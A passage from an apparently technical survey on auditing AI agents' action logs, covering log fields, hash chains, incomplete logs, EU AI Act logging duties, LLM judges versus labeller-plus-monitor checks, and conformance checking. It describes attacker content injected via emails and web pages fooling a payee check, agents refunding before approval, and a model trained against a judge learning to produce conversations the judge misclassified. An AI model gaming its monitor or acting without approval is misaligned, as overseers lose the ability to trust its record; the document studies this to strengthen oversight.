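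It also makes the verdict depend on history, and outsiders can write into part of that history because agents read emails and web pages from strangers. When Kekatos and colleagues tested this weakness, the simple check wrongly accepted the attacker's payee in 94% of the 403 attacked banking runs it had previously flagged. For email recipients, the figure was 99% of 203 runs. They then tightened the check to rely only on answers to lookups the agent had actually issued. After this change, the tested manipulation failed in every run, and the check caught as many attacks and raised as many false alarms as before.

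The fix covers only the tested kind of manipulation, and it assumes that the tool answering the lookup returns trustworthy results. The simple and tightened checks performed identically on runs without the manipulation, so an auditor who tries both on ordinary logs would see no reason to prefer the tightened check, even though it is safer.

### Which fields the log needs

Kekatos and colleagues also counted how often each collection records the information that rules about history need.

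| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| real timestamps | none | none | none |
| state before and after | none | none | none |

Without timestamps, nobody can check whether a confirmation was less than 24 hours old. The team had to write its own logs to test such rules. MonPoly passed a data export made 12 hours after consent and flagged one made after 48 hours. This shows that the monitor handles time correctly, but it doesn't measure how often real agents act on stale consent.

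Adding an approval field to the logs would not be enough, because the runs themselves contain few approvals to record. Every AgentDojo run has one user message, at the start, so the agent can never propose an action and wait for an answer. STAC has more conversation, and a search of the users' messages found language granting permission in 39 chains, but it came before the harmful step in only 3 of them (0.6% of all chains).

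The team then made the same count on τ-bench, a collection of customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. Its written policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything. In 1,039 of its 1,980 runs (52.5%), the customer explicitly gave permission before the change. So agents' logs can contain approvals when someone is there to give them. But none of τ-bench's 26 tools records an approval, so the confirmations exist only as sentences in the chat, where a person or program has to recognise them. About 89% of the runs contain a change, and the search found no permission in roughly four in ten of those. Some may be breaches of the policy, and in others the customer may have agreed in words that the search missed.

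From these gaps, Kekatos and colleagues derived a list of twelve fields that every event should carry. For the retailer's refund of order 502, they might look like this:

| Field | Example | A question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | Monday 09:40:12 | Was the approval recent enough? |
| actor | refund agent | Did the agent or an employee do this? |
| tool | payment service | Which program carried it out? |
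| action | refund | Does a voucher from another tool count too? |
| object | order 502 | Was the approval for the same order? |
| recipient | customer's bank account | Has the retailer paid this account before? |
| source | order database | Where did the account number come from? |
| approval_id | approval 7731 | Has the agent already used this approval? |
| session_id | case 17 | Which trace does the event belong to? |
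| state_before | order paid | Was there anything left to refund? |
| state_after | order refunded | Did the refund go through? |
| trust_domain | internal system | Could an outsider have written this? |

The software that runs the agent has all of this information when it calls a tool, so recording it should add little overhead. Some of the retailer's rules require more than this list. Checking Rule C requires the text of the refusal, and checking Rule B requires an event that marks the end of a run. If an agent makes several calls at once, the log also needs a number linking each result to its call, or the auditor may not know which result came from which lookup.

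Logs need to record more when agents hand work to other agents. According to a proposal for an auditing architecture at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, existing logs capture isolated events and often fail to show who delegated a task to whom, what the user wanted, and how the agent's authorization changed along the way. If a helper agent refunds order 502, the auditor has to know whether the approval given to the main agent extended to the helper.

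### Who should write the log

The surrounding software, not the model, should write the log. A language model can produce the sentence "I checked the approval and it was valid" whether or not it called the approval service. The software that carries out the tool calls can record which calls it received and what they returned. The log should also include the model's sentence, recorded as a message. The approval service should create approval events, for the same reason that Kahani and colleagues let only the application's own consent mechanism create consent events.

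This arrangement works only if every action passes through the software that keeps the log. If an agent can run arbitrary commands, one logged event called "run command" may contain a hundred separate actions. The retailer would then have to log at a lower level, for example at the payment service, which every refund must pass through.

A log kept away from the model still needs protection from the company. Emirdag (2026), in *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, notes that an operator can change the logs it controls and that no third party vouches for them. AGTP-LOG, a proposal also at the IETF, partly addresses this by having the platform that runs the log sign each statement with a cryptographic key. The agent does not have the key, so it cannot forge its own record. However, if the retailer runs both the agent and the platform, it can still sign any statement it likes.

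### What a hash chain proves

Many proposed log formats use a hash chain to make later changes visible. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find two different records with the same fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If somebody adds an approval to the retailer's log after the refund has gone out, the new record's fingerprint will not match the one stored in the next record, so the auditor can see where the chain breaks. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format of this kind that uses SHA-256, a widely used hash function. It also prescribes one exact way of writing each record, because otherwise two programs could write the same record with its fields in different orders and get different fingerprints.

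A hash chain alone gives little protection against the owner of the log. Whoever adds the false approval can recompute all the later fingerprints, and an ordinary laptop can do this for millions of records in seconds. The chain becomes useful once somebody outside the company holds a copy of a recent fingerprint. *PALA-1 Audit Records* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026) describes publishing the latest fingerprint to an outside service as an option. If the retailer does this every hour, it cannot secretly rewrite anything older than the last publication, though it can still rewrite or delete later records.

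Even a chain with an outside witness proves only that the records have not changed. They may have been false when the software wrote them, and the software may not have recorded everything. If nobody connected the voucher tool to the log, the chain will still pass verification, even though it contains no vouchers. To find such gaps, the auditor needs a second record from another source. The retailer's bank, for example, has its own list of outgoing payments, and any payment there without a matching refund event would show that the log is incomplete.

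Protecting privacy can also make a log less useful. Sharif's format can store fingerprints of the agent's inputs and outputs. An auditor who later receives a message can confirm that it is the original, but nobody can recover the message from its fingerprint. If the retailer keeps only the fingerprint of a refusal, auditors can never check that refusal against Rule C.

### Reaching a verdict when events are missing

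Logs also have gaps for innocent reasons, such as a server outage. Simple checkers assume that anything missing from the log did not happen, so they report a violation when the record of a required approval is lost. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) avoids this by letting each basic statement be true, false or unknown. A rule can still be true or false when part of it is unknown. For example, an exempt order satisfies "approved or exempt" even if its approval records are lost.

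Suppose the retailer's log is missing only Monday from 09:00 to 10:00, and the auditor knows about the gap. The verdict on a refund depends on where the gap falls relative to the refund and on how the retailer interprets "get confirmation before refunding".

| What the log shows for the order | A confirmation for this order is enough | The confirmation must not have been withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
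| confirmation at 08:30, refund at 10:30 | allowed | unknown |
| no confirmation, refund at 10:30 | unknown | unknown |
| no confirmation, refund at 08:45 | violation | violation |

In the top row, the customer may have withdrawn the confirmation during the missing hour. In the bottom row, the log is complete up to the refund, so the refund breaks the rule regardless of what happened later. An auditor cannot declare any of these traces compliant as a whole, because the missing hour might contain another refund that nobody confirmed.

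Garg and colleagues' method checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns the remainder as a smaller policy. For the middle row, the remainder would be "the customer confirmed this order between 09:00 and 10:00". If the retailer later recovers that hour from a backup, the auditor has to check only the remainder. Garg and colleagues proved that the procedure always finishes, that any extended log satisfies the remainder exactly when it satisfies the original policy, and that the remainder contains only statements that could not be decided from the log.

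The same procedure handles events that have not happened yet and questions that a person has to answer. Garg and colleagues applied it to the 84 clauses in HIPAA, the American health privacy law, that cover sending patient data. One clause lets a hospital send information to the police if it believes that a death was suspicious, and no program can determine what the hospital believed. The researchers estimated that a program could decide every basic statement in 17 of the clauses and at least 80% of the statements in another 24. People would have to decide a larger share of the statements in the other 43.

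Two logs can also contradict each other. For example, the refund agent's log may contain an approval that the approval service has no record of. Basin, Klaedtke, Marinovic and Zălinescu addressed such cases in a 2012 paper on incomplete and disagreeing logs (cited in *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains*, 2018). They too used a logic with three truth values, so an auditor can treat the disputed approval as unknown instead of choosing which log to believe. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) extends the idea to events that arrive late, as often happens when several computers send their records to one place. Its monitor uses the third value for whatever is still unknown and issues more verdicts as late events arrive.

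Another approach is to ask what must have happened during the gap for the trace to conform. Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues (2016), in *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs*, distinguish strong compliance from conditional compliance, which depends on assumptions about events missing from the log. The distinction is useful in a report, but an auditor can abuse it by assuming a lost approval, which would make almost any unapproved refund conditionally compliant. That assumption is reasonable only if there is independent evidence of a gap at the right time. Consecutive record numbers and hash chains help because they reveal where a record is missing from the middle of the log.

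### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those used in sensitive areas such as hiring and border control (Annex III) and those that are part of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). The systems must be able to record events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

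Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the Act does not specify whether logs must include approvals. Article 12 also does not mention hash chains or any other protection against tampering. A company could plausibly comply with it and still be unable to tell from its log whether a rule like Rule A was followed. Article 12 probably doesn't cover the retailer's refund agent anyway, because it applies only to high-risk systems.

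These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, citing the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for changing the Act. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

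Once the duties apply, companies must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the blog post *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026), which cites Articles 19 and 26. Six months is enough for a rule with a 24-hour limit, but it may be too short for the rule about erased personal data, because a message could violate that rule years after the deletion request.

Two standards are meant to fill in the technical detail, but neither was final in early June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). The one from ISO, the international standards organisation, had only just become a final draft, and ISO's page, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, lists it as "under publication". The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is intended to support the AI Act. It covers how to choose which events to log and refers to the ISO text for further help,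 according to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*. Its public enquiry ran from 28 May to 27 July 2026 (ISS, the Serbian standards institute, 2026, *AI trustworthiness framework*). Following it will create a legal presumption of compliance only after the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal.

The formats by Sharif, Emirdag, and Sparysh and Verteletskyi have a weaker standing because they are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the IETF and that expire after six months unless renewed. Sharif's latest version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Its "Standards Track" label is the status its author hopes it will reach and does not mean that the IETF has approved it. A retailer can use such a format today, but doing so does not show that its logs meet the AI Act.

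## Turning free text into checkable events

The formula for Rule A uses the symbols *refund* and *approval*, but a log contains tool calls, database records and sentences. Before a program can check the formula, a labeller has to decide which symbols hold at each event. If the labeller makes a mistake, the verdict can be wrong even when the formula is right and the log is complete.

### What a labeller does

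Alamdari and colleagues define a labeller as a function that takes the trace up to and including the current event and returns the set of symbols that hold at that event. The checker receives only these sets. In the refund trace, the labeller returns {approval(502)} for the approval service's answer and {refund(502)} for the call that pays the refund. It returns the empty set for the message telling the customer that the money is on its way, because that message is neither a refund nor a refusal.

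The labeller often needs the earlier events too. Suppose the agent writes, "We can't refund this order because the return period has ended." This is clearly a refusal, but to decide whether it gives the real reason, the labeller has to find the approval service's response, perhaps thirty events earlier, which may show that the customer had reached a limit on refunds. Similarly, "Yes, go ahead" confirms only what the agent last proposed, so the labeller has to find that proposal.

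Sometimes the deciding fact is missing from the trace. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, study actions that look harmless but break a company's policy because of facts the agent could not see. If an auditor's labeller also lacks those facts, it should return "unknown" instead of guessing. A checker with three truth values, like the one by Garg and colleagues, can handle that result.

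### Parsers, keywords, people and language models

| Labeller | Cost per event | Typical error | Rule A (approval before refund) | Rule C (real reason for a refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parser | almost nothing | misses actions by tools it does not know | sufficient if the log records approvals | cannot judge the reason |
| keyword rule | almost nothing | matches the wrong word or misses a paraphrase | works if tool names are consistent | finds some refusals, cannot judge the reason |
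| person | minutes | gets tired, applies the definition unevenly | accurate but wasteful | usually the best available |
| language model | seconds and a small fee | repeats one misjudgement across the whole log | unnecessary if a parser works | affordable, but needs validation |

A parser reads structured fields, such as a tool's name and arguments. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) demonstrates this on three cooperating agents, one of which answers questions about the weather while the others greet the user and say goodbye. One rule required the greeting agent, whenever it received control, to call the greeting tool next and then immediately return control. All ten runs with a strong model followed the rules, but some of the ten runs broke them when a small model ran the greeting and farewell agents. The check ignored the agents' text because wording varies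 between runs, which makes text matching fragile. *AgentLTL* (2026) also checks tool calls, and its reports distinguish routing errors from wrong arguments and skipped branches.

A parser is enough to check Rule A unless approvals exist only as sentences in a chat, as in τ-bench. Matching keywords is a poor substitute for reading those sentences, as with the script that matched "ack" inside "Slack".

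If a person needs two minutes to judge a refusal under Rule C, judging 10,000 refusals takes about 333 hours, so auditors with that many will probably use a language model to judge most of them and people to judge a sample.

### Judge or labeller: the TRAC study

A language model can also do the whole check. The auditor gives the model, called an LLM judge, the trace and the rule in ordinary English and asks whether the trace obeys the rule. Alamdari and colleagues compared LLM judges with their own system, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), in which the language model only labels events and a temporal-logic monitor, which rewrites the formula after each event, determines the verdict.

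The experiments used three text environments. In Trucks, an agent plans the delivery of 20 packages under 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. In TextWorld, it cooks a meal under four rules, one of which is to examine every item immediately after taking it. In ScienceWorld, it uses a thermometer under five rules, one of which is to measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box. Several language models acted as the agents. They were given the rules but sometimes broke them, and the auditing methods had to identify each violation and the step where it occurred.

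The team tested four methods over 40 runs:

- a judge with only the log and the rules
- a judge that also received one to three examples per rule of the agent obeying or breaking it
- a judge with those examples and a correct list of the symbols that held at every step
- TRAC with a language model as its labeller

TRAC had the highest F1 score in all three environments. Even small models used as labellers did better than the largest models used as judges. The paper presents the scores only in a bar chart, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gap.

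The judges with correct labels didn't have to work out what had happened at any step, yet the labels did not reliably raise their scores. Their main difficulty was therefore applying rules about order to the events, which a monitor does without error.

The paper does tabulate how accurately the models labelled individual symbols. Three of the six models are shown here.

| Labelling model | Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
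|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

Alamdari and colleagues call the models highly effective labellers, which seems too generous for Trucks. All six scored between 77% and 79% there, so a better model would probably not help. One possible cause of these scores is the labelling prompt, which asks whether an action satisfies a symbol. Many of the truck rules depend on which areas of the truck are free, and that cannot be determined from the action alone.

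The comparison also favours TRAC because the team determined the correct answers by running the same monitor on perfect labels, so TRAC with a perfect labeller would score 100% by definition. TRAC also shares the monitor's conventions, some of which are debatable. For example, the monitor starts a rule afresh after reporting a violation. If the rule allows one refund per order, the monitor would flag the second refund, treat the third as a new first refund, and flag the fourth. A judge that sensibly flagged the third as well would lose points. Human reviewers would have provided a more independent standard.

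The judges also had no tools. A current agent could write a short program to check the order of events, and Alamdari and colleagues suggest testing this. But such an agent would be building its own monitor, so a good result would support separating labelling from checking.

### How distance and the number of rules affect a judge

In a second set of experiments, the team made labelling trivial by generating artificial traces with steps like "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". Half the traces satisfied the rule being tested, so guessing would score 50%. The simple rule was F (A and X F B), which means that A happens at some point and B happens later. The complex rule accepted any of sixteen longer sequences of events.

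As the gap between A and B grew from 1 to 1,000 steps, smaller models began to fail at about 10 steps and ended close to guessing. Frontier models (the most capable ones available) stayed accurate on the simple rule but became less accurate on the complex one as the gap grew. When the number of rules rose from 1 to 20, smaller models got noticeably worse even on simple rules, while frontier models got worse on complex ones. Describing more objects at each step had the same effect. Neither more precise wording nor adding the LTL formula reliably helped.

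The traces also grew longer as the gap widened, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of distance from that of length. This matters little for an auditor, because long gaps occur only in long traces. A bigger limitation is that newer models may handle longer gaps than the seven the paper lists, which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results do not rule out that language models can check a simple rule like Rule A, but an auditor would have to test how far a particular judge can be trusted, whereas a monitor with correct labels makes no mistakes on traces of any length.

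Judges cost less for a single rule, because they read the trace once, while a labeller may need a separate call for every event. With many rules, labelling can cost less, since the auditor can store the labels and reuse them. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) extends this reuse with a system that writes a ledger for each trace before seeing any policy, then checks later policies against the ledger. However, the ledger may omit a detail that a later policy needs.

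### Later results, including some that favour judges

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) reports the best result for a judge. He built an artificial refund desk and tested judges on 400 short traces, of which 100 were correct and 300 contained one deliberately inserted fault. In 200 of the faulty traces, the agent's final reply was the same as in a correct trace, as when the agent paid the right amount without first checking whether the customer was eligible. A 14-billion-parameter model told to check each step flagged all 200 of these and none of the correct traces.

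The judge even caught faults that a set of eight formal rules missed. In 50 traces, the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. None of the rules required reading the policy, but the judge had the written procedure and caught the omission. Mohammadi later added a rule about the order of steps, which caught all 50 traces but also flagged 27 of 47 real agent runs that had passed the original eight rules.

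The judge was much worse at checking the reply itself, catching 9 of 50 invented promises to the customer. Rule C requires the same kind of reading, so this result suggests that a similar model might do poorly there. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters wrongly flagged every correct trace. The traces were only about six steps long, so the experiment does not contradict the finding about distance.

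Training a judge on known violations may help. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) generated conversations containing such violations and trained a small judge on them. The judge outperformed leading general-purpose models and also did well in business areas outside its training data.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 airline and retail conversations on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Human reviewers labelled 120 of them and found 11 in which the agent changed a database record against policy. An automated judge passed at least 10 of the 11, even when it had the policy document. One that it passed was a polite conversation in which the agent cancelled a reservation it should have refused to cancel. A stronger judge passed 6 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

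A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether a change was expected with whether one occurred. Comparing the program with the judges is somewhat unfair, because it took the expected answer from the benchmark's answer key. A real retailer would not have that key and would need a formula to supply the answer. Still, the program reliably detected whether the record had changed, and an auditor can get that information from any good log.

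The judge in *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) erred in the opposite direction. It received one policy at a time, with the relevant part of a flight-booking conversation and the tool evidence, so its task was as narrow as a labeller's. It flagged 159 of 207 cases, while human reviewers found only 42 violations.

One policy required the customer's explicit confirmation before any change to a booking, and all of the judge's alarms on that policy were false. The agent hardly ever changed a booking, so the policy almost never applied. A formula that checks for a confirmation only when a parser finds a change would have prevented most or all of these alarms. The auditor should therefore not only keep the question narrow but also ask it only at events where the rule can fail.

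### How label errors add up

Small error rates become large ones over a long trace. Suppose a conforming trace has 200 events, and at each event there is an independent 0.5% chance of a false label that triggers an alarm. The probability that the trace passes is

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the checker flags 63% of conforming traces. If 1% of the retailer's 10,000 traces contain a real violation, the auditor will get about 6,300 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. To keep the share of conforming traces flagged at 5%, the labeller could make such an error only about once in 3,900 events.

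Real errors are correlated. A language model that mislabels a phrase once will probably mislabel it each time, so the errors will cluster in fewer traces than independent errors would. The total number of false labels stays the same, but the auditor can find the shared cause and fix it.

The calculation also assumes that an error at any event can trigger an alarm. If a trace contains only two refusals and a reliable program finds them, checking Rule C takes two judgements, and the same 0.5% error rate produces false alarms on only 1% of conforming traces. False alarms become more common if a language model also has to find the refusals. A message that it mistakes for a refusal will probably trigger an alarm, because the message won't give a reason for refusing.

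False labels can hide violations too. Suppose the labeller has a 0.5% chance of mistaking any event for an approval of order 502. If the agent refunds the order without approval after 200 events, there is a 63% chance that the labeller has already recorded at least one false approval, and the checker will then find no violation. If the rule instead required approval at the event immediately before the refund, the chance of missing the violation would be only 0.5%. Whether a labeller is accurate enough therefore depends on the formula being checked.

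Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound, meaning that its definite verdicts are always correct. The theorem assumes a perfect labeller, one that never assigns a wrong symbol or omits a relevant one. This assumption is necessary because the monitor checks only the labels, not the events themselves. If the labeller misses the approval for order 502, the monitor correctly reports that the labelled trace violates Rule A, even though the actual trace does not.

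Part of the guarantee can still hold if the labeller errs in only one direction. Suppose that, for Rule A, the labeller never misses a refund and never records an approval that didn't happen, but sometimes misses a real approval. Every real violation still triggers an alarm, because the refund is in the labelled trace and no approval comes before it. Some alarms will be false, and a person can review those. The retailer can come close to this kind of labelling by counting only the approval service's records as approvals.

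### Validating a labeller

An auditor should measure a labelling model's errors before relying on its verdicts. Checking that it gives the same verdict twice is not enough. The judge model in Im's study repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, repeated calls agreed on over 90% of labels, but the judge matched the human reviewers on only 39.6%.

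The usual method is to have people label a set of events by hand without seeing the labeller's answers, which could influence them. These people need the whole trace up to each event, or they will have to guess at the same facts as a labeller that sees one message at a time. They should also judge what the agent actually did rather than rely on the test case's design. When Wu and Gong reviewed 600 traces by hand, they changed 32 labels (5.3%) that had come from the design of the test cases.

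Refusals may be rare, so a random sample of events could contain hardly any. The auditor can instead sample separately from the events the labeller marked as refusals and from the rest, then weight each group by its share of the log when calculating error rates. Both samples should exclude events used to write or adjust the labeller's prompt.

An auditor needs to measure the labeller's sensitivity and specificity separately for each symbol. The judge tested by Mishra and colleagues found 38 of the 42 real violations (90% sensitivity) but passed only 44 of the 165 conforming cases (27% specificity). These figures combine four policies, and the judge's reliability varied between them. It was right 65% of the time when it reported that the agent had failed to mention an upgrade, but never when it reported a violation of the confirmation policy. The auditor also needs both rates to correct an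 estimated violation rate for the labeller's mistakes.

The hand-labelled set has to be large enough to support the claimed error rate. If the labeller makes no mistakes on 600 randomly chosen events, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.5%. Showing that it errs less than once in 3,900 events would take about 11,700 events without a mistake. Few audits can label that many events by hand, which is another reason to use a parser wherever possible and limit the number of events that need judgement.

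Real violations may be too rare to measure sensitivity well, so the auditor can create some. Mohammadi paired each faulty trace with the correct trace it came from and subtracted the share of correct traces flagged from the share of faulty ones flagged. This showed that a judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults in each category, but it flagged the matching correct traces just as often. For Rule C, the auditor could take an honest refusal, replace the reason with a false one, and check that the label changes. Invented violations may be easier to detect than real ones, so they can supplement the hand-labelled set but not replace it.

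At least two people should label the same events independently. Their raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common. If 98% of refusals are honest, a labeller that calls every refusal honest will agree with a perfect reviewer 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the labeller that always answers "honest" gets 0. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, the two reviewers disagreed on one case out of 208, for a kappa of 0.985, while the judge's kappa against their shared answers was 0.084. Both reviewers had co-written the paper, and outsiders might have disagreed more. If reviewers often disagree, the definition of the symbol is probably unclear, and the policy's owner should clarify it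 before the labeller's accuracy is judged.

The auditor should repeat the validation whenever the model, the prompt or the software that runs the model changes. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge's prompt on a newer version of that software, the judge flagged 20% to 26% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, down from 34% to 76%. Changing the audited agent can also matter, because a new agent may phrase its refusals differently.

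Training against a labeller is especially risky because the model can learn to fool it. Mishra and colleagues rewarded a model for provoking violations in another agent, and used a judge to help decide what counted as a violation. During one training run, the judge's count of confirmation violations rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed program confirmed none of them. The model had learned to produce conversations that the judge misclassified. An agent trained to satisfy a Rule C labeller could similarly learn to write refusals that sound honest, so the auditor should have a separate labeller, or human reviewers, that play no part in its training.

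## Checking one complete trace or output

Once a labeller has turned a log into symbols, a program can compare each trace with the rule. Some programs only answer yes or no. Others work out what the agent still has to do, or how many changes would make the trace acceptable. Suppose the refund agent produces this trace:

1. the agent opens case 17
2. tool call: look up order 502
3. tool result: delivered twelve days ago, price €80
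4. tool call: ask the approval service about a refund for order 502
5. tool call: pay the refund for order 502
6. tool result: approved
7. tool result: paid
8. the agent closes case 17

The agent sent the refund at the same time as the request for approval instead of waiting for the answer. The approval service happened to approve the refund, so the customer received the right amount, and an auditor who looked only at the outcome would find nothing wrong.

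### Running an automaton for Rule A

The Rule A machine for order 502 starts in the state *waiting*. An approval moves it to *approved*, and a refund call moves it to *violated*. Both of those states are final.

Events 1 to 4 leave the machine in *waiting*, since event 4 is only a request for approval. Event 5 moves it to *violated*, and the approval in event 6 comes too late to change that. The auditor now knows that the trace breaks Rule A at event 5.

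The result depends on how the auditor defines "refund". If the auditor had defined it as the confirmation in event 7, the machine would have reached *approved* at event 6, and the trace would have passed. The call is the better choice here because the agent commits the retailer's money when it makes the call.

### Rewriting the formula for Rule B

A program can check Rule B, G (opened → F closed), by formula progression, which means replacing the formula after each event with whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. Rule B needs only two rewriting steps:

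- "F closed" becomes "true" if the current event closes the case. Otherwise it stays as it is.
- "G p" becomes "p, starting from this event, and G p for the rest of the trace". The program then rewrites p too.

The table shows both checks on the same trace, with B standing for the whole of Rule B.

| Event | State of the machine for Rule A | What remains of Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| before the first event | waiting | B |
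| 1 (case opened) | waiting | F closed, and B |
| 2 to 4 | waiting | F closed, and B |
| 5 (refund called) | violated | F closed, and B |
| 6 and 7 | violated | F closed, and B |
| 8 (case closed) | violated | B |

After event 8, only B remains. It begins with "always", which counts as true when there are no events left to check, so the trace satisfies Rule B. If the run had ended after event 7, "F closed" would have remained and the trace would have violated the rule.

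Alamdari and colleagues used progression instead of automata in TRAC, partly because people can read the remaining formula. A reviewer can see from "F closed" that the case is still open, but couldn't see that from a state number. An auditor can also add a rule without building a new automaton. TRAC keeps an event as evidence only if it changed the formula, so for Rule B it would keep events 1 and 8, and a reviewer could skip the other six.

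A simple progression program can report a violation late, because it reports one only when the formula simplifies to "false". Suppose one rule requires the agent to close the case and another forbids it. The combined formula, "F closed, and G not closed", stays unchanged until the agent closes the case, even though no trace could satisfy it. A separate test is needed to find such contradictions.

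### Counting the cheapest repairs

An alignment compares the trace with a whole procedure and finds the insertions and deletions that make them match with the lowest total penalty. The method comes from process mining, which uses event logs to study how organisations actually carry out their work. Suppose the retailer's refund procedure has eight steps: open the case, look up the order, receive the order data, ask for approval, receive the approval, call the refund tool, receive confirmation of payment, and close the case.

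| Trace | open | look up | order data | ask | – | refund | approved | paid | close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Procedure** | open | look up | order data | ask | approved | refund | – | paid | close |

Seven steps match. The repairs insert an approval before the refund and delete the approval after it. If each insertion or deletion counts as 1, the repairs total 2. Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, call a match a synchronous move, an insertion a model move and a deletion a log move.

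Another alignment with the same cost leaves the approval where it is, deletes the refund before it and inserts a refund after it. An auditor could read the first alignment as a late approval and this one as an early refund. Their equal costs give no reason to prefer either, so the auditor should not assume that the one the program returns shows the cause of the error.

### What each method costs

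A fixed automaton reads the trace once and does one table lookup per event. The retailer needs one small automaton for each order, and a rule about nested jobs also needs a stack. Progression takes similarly little computation for simple rules if the program simplifies the formula as it goes. Without that simplification, if a case opens three times before it closes, the formula will contain three copies of "F closed".

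Computing an alignment with a fixed automaton takes more work, roughly in proportion to the length of the trace multiplied by the number of arrows in the automaton. This is still trivial for the retailer's eight-step procedure, but the work can grow sharply when a procedure allows steps to run in parallel. If thirty checks may happen in any order, there are 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible sets of finished checks, and an automaton needs a separate state for each.

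Process analysts therefore often use Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places to show which activities can happen next. A net can describe thirty parallel checks with a few dozen places. But Schwanen and van der Aalst proved that finding an optimal alignment is PSPACE-complete even for *safe* nets, in which no place ever holds more than one token. The problem is as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input, and no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty comes from how compact the nets are. A safe net describes a regular language, just as a finite automaton does, but the equivalent automaton can be exponentially larger.

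A process tree is a simpler kind of diagram that builds a procedure from nested blocks for sequence, choice, repetition and parallel work. Even deciding whether a trace fits a process tree is NP-complete, so again no known method is always fast. The alignment problem can be solved efficiently if each activity appears only once in the tree, or if the model is a net where a single token moves around and nothing happens in parallel.

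These results concern the worst case, and existing programs handle many real logs. An auditor who only wants to know whether the agent issued a refund without approval does not need an alignment. It makes more sense to run the automaton on every trace and align only those that fail. Identical sequences of events have the same alignment, so the program needs to align each distinct sequence only once.

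### Runs that stop early

In the example, the refund call in event 5 permanently breaks Rule A, but Rule B can't be judged until the run ends. *AgentLTL* makes the same distinction when it checks an agent live, so a rule can block a tool call only if a partial trace can definitely break it.

That leaves runs that the log shows only in part. The auditor should first find out why the record stops:

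- **The run ended normally.** The auditor can apply every rule.
- **The run crashed or hit a limit.** It is over, so an open case violates Rule B. But the cause may be the software and not the agent, and the report should record that.
- **Only the recording stopped.** The agent may have continued, so violations already found still stand, but the verdict on an open case is "not yet decided". The remaining formula, "F closed", tells the auditor what to look for if more of the log turns up.

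Alignments need the same care when a recording is incomplete. Suppose the recording stops right after event 5. An alignment with the full procedure inserts an approval before the refund, then adds the confirmation and the closing of the case, for a total of three deviations. If the auditor instead allows the procedure to stop partway, the only deviation is the missing approval, which is the agent's only error so far.

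Stopping a run can also distort its score. In one set of *AgentLTL* experiments, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.87 out of 1 when the software blocked calls that broke a rule but let the agent continue. The score fell to 0.53 when the software ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Some of that drop probably reflects steps the agent never got to take.

### Scores instead of verdicts

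A yes-or-no verdict treats a trace with one late approval like a trace with twenty unapproved refunds. Process mining has several scores that distinguish them, which Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*. One counts the broken rules. Another replays the trace on a diagram and counts the tokens that are missing or left over. The most common modern one is alignment fitness:

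fitness = 1 − (cost of the cheapest alignment / cost of the worst alignment)

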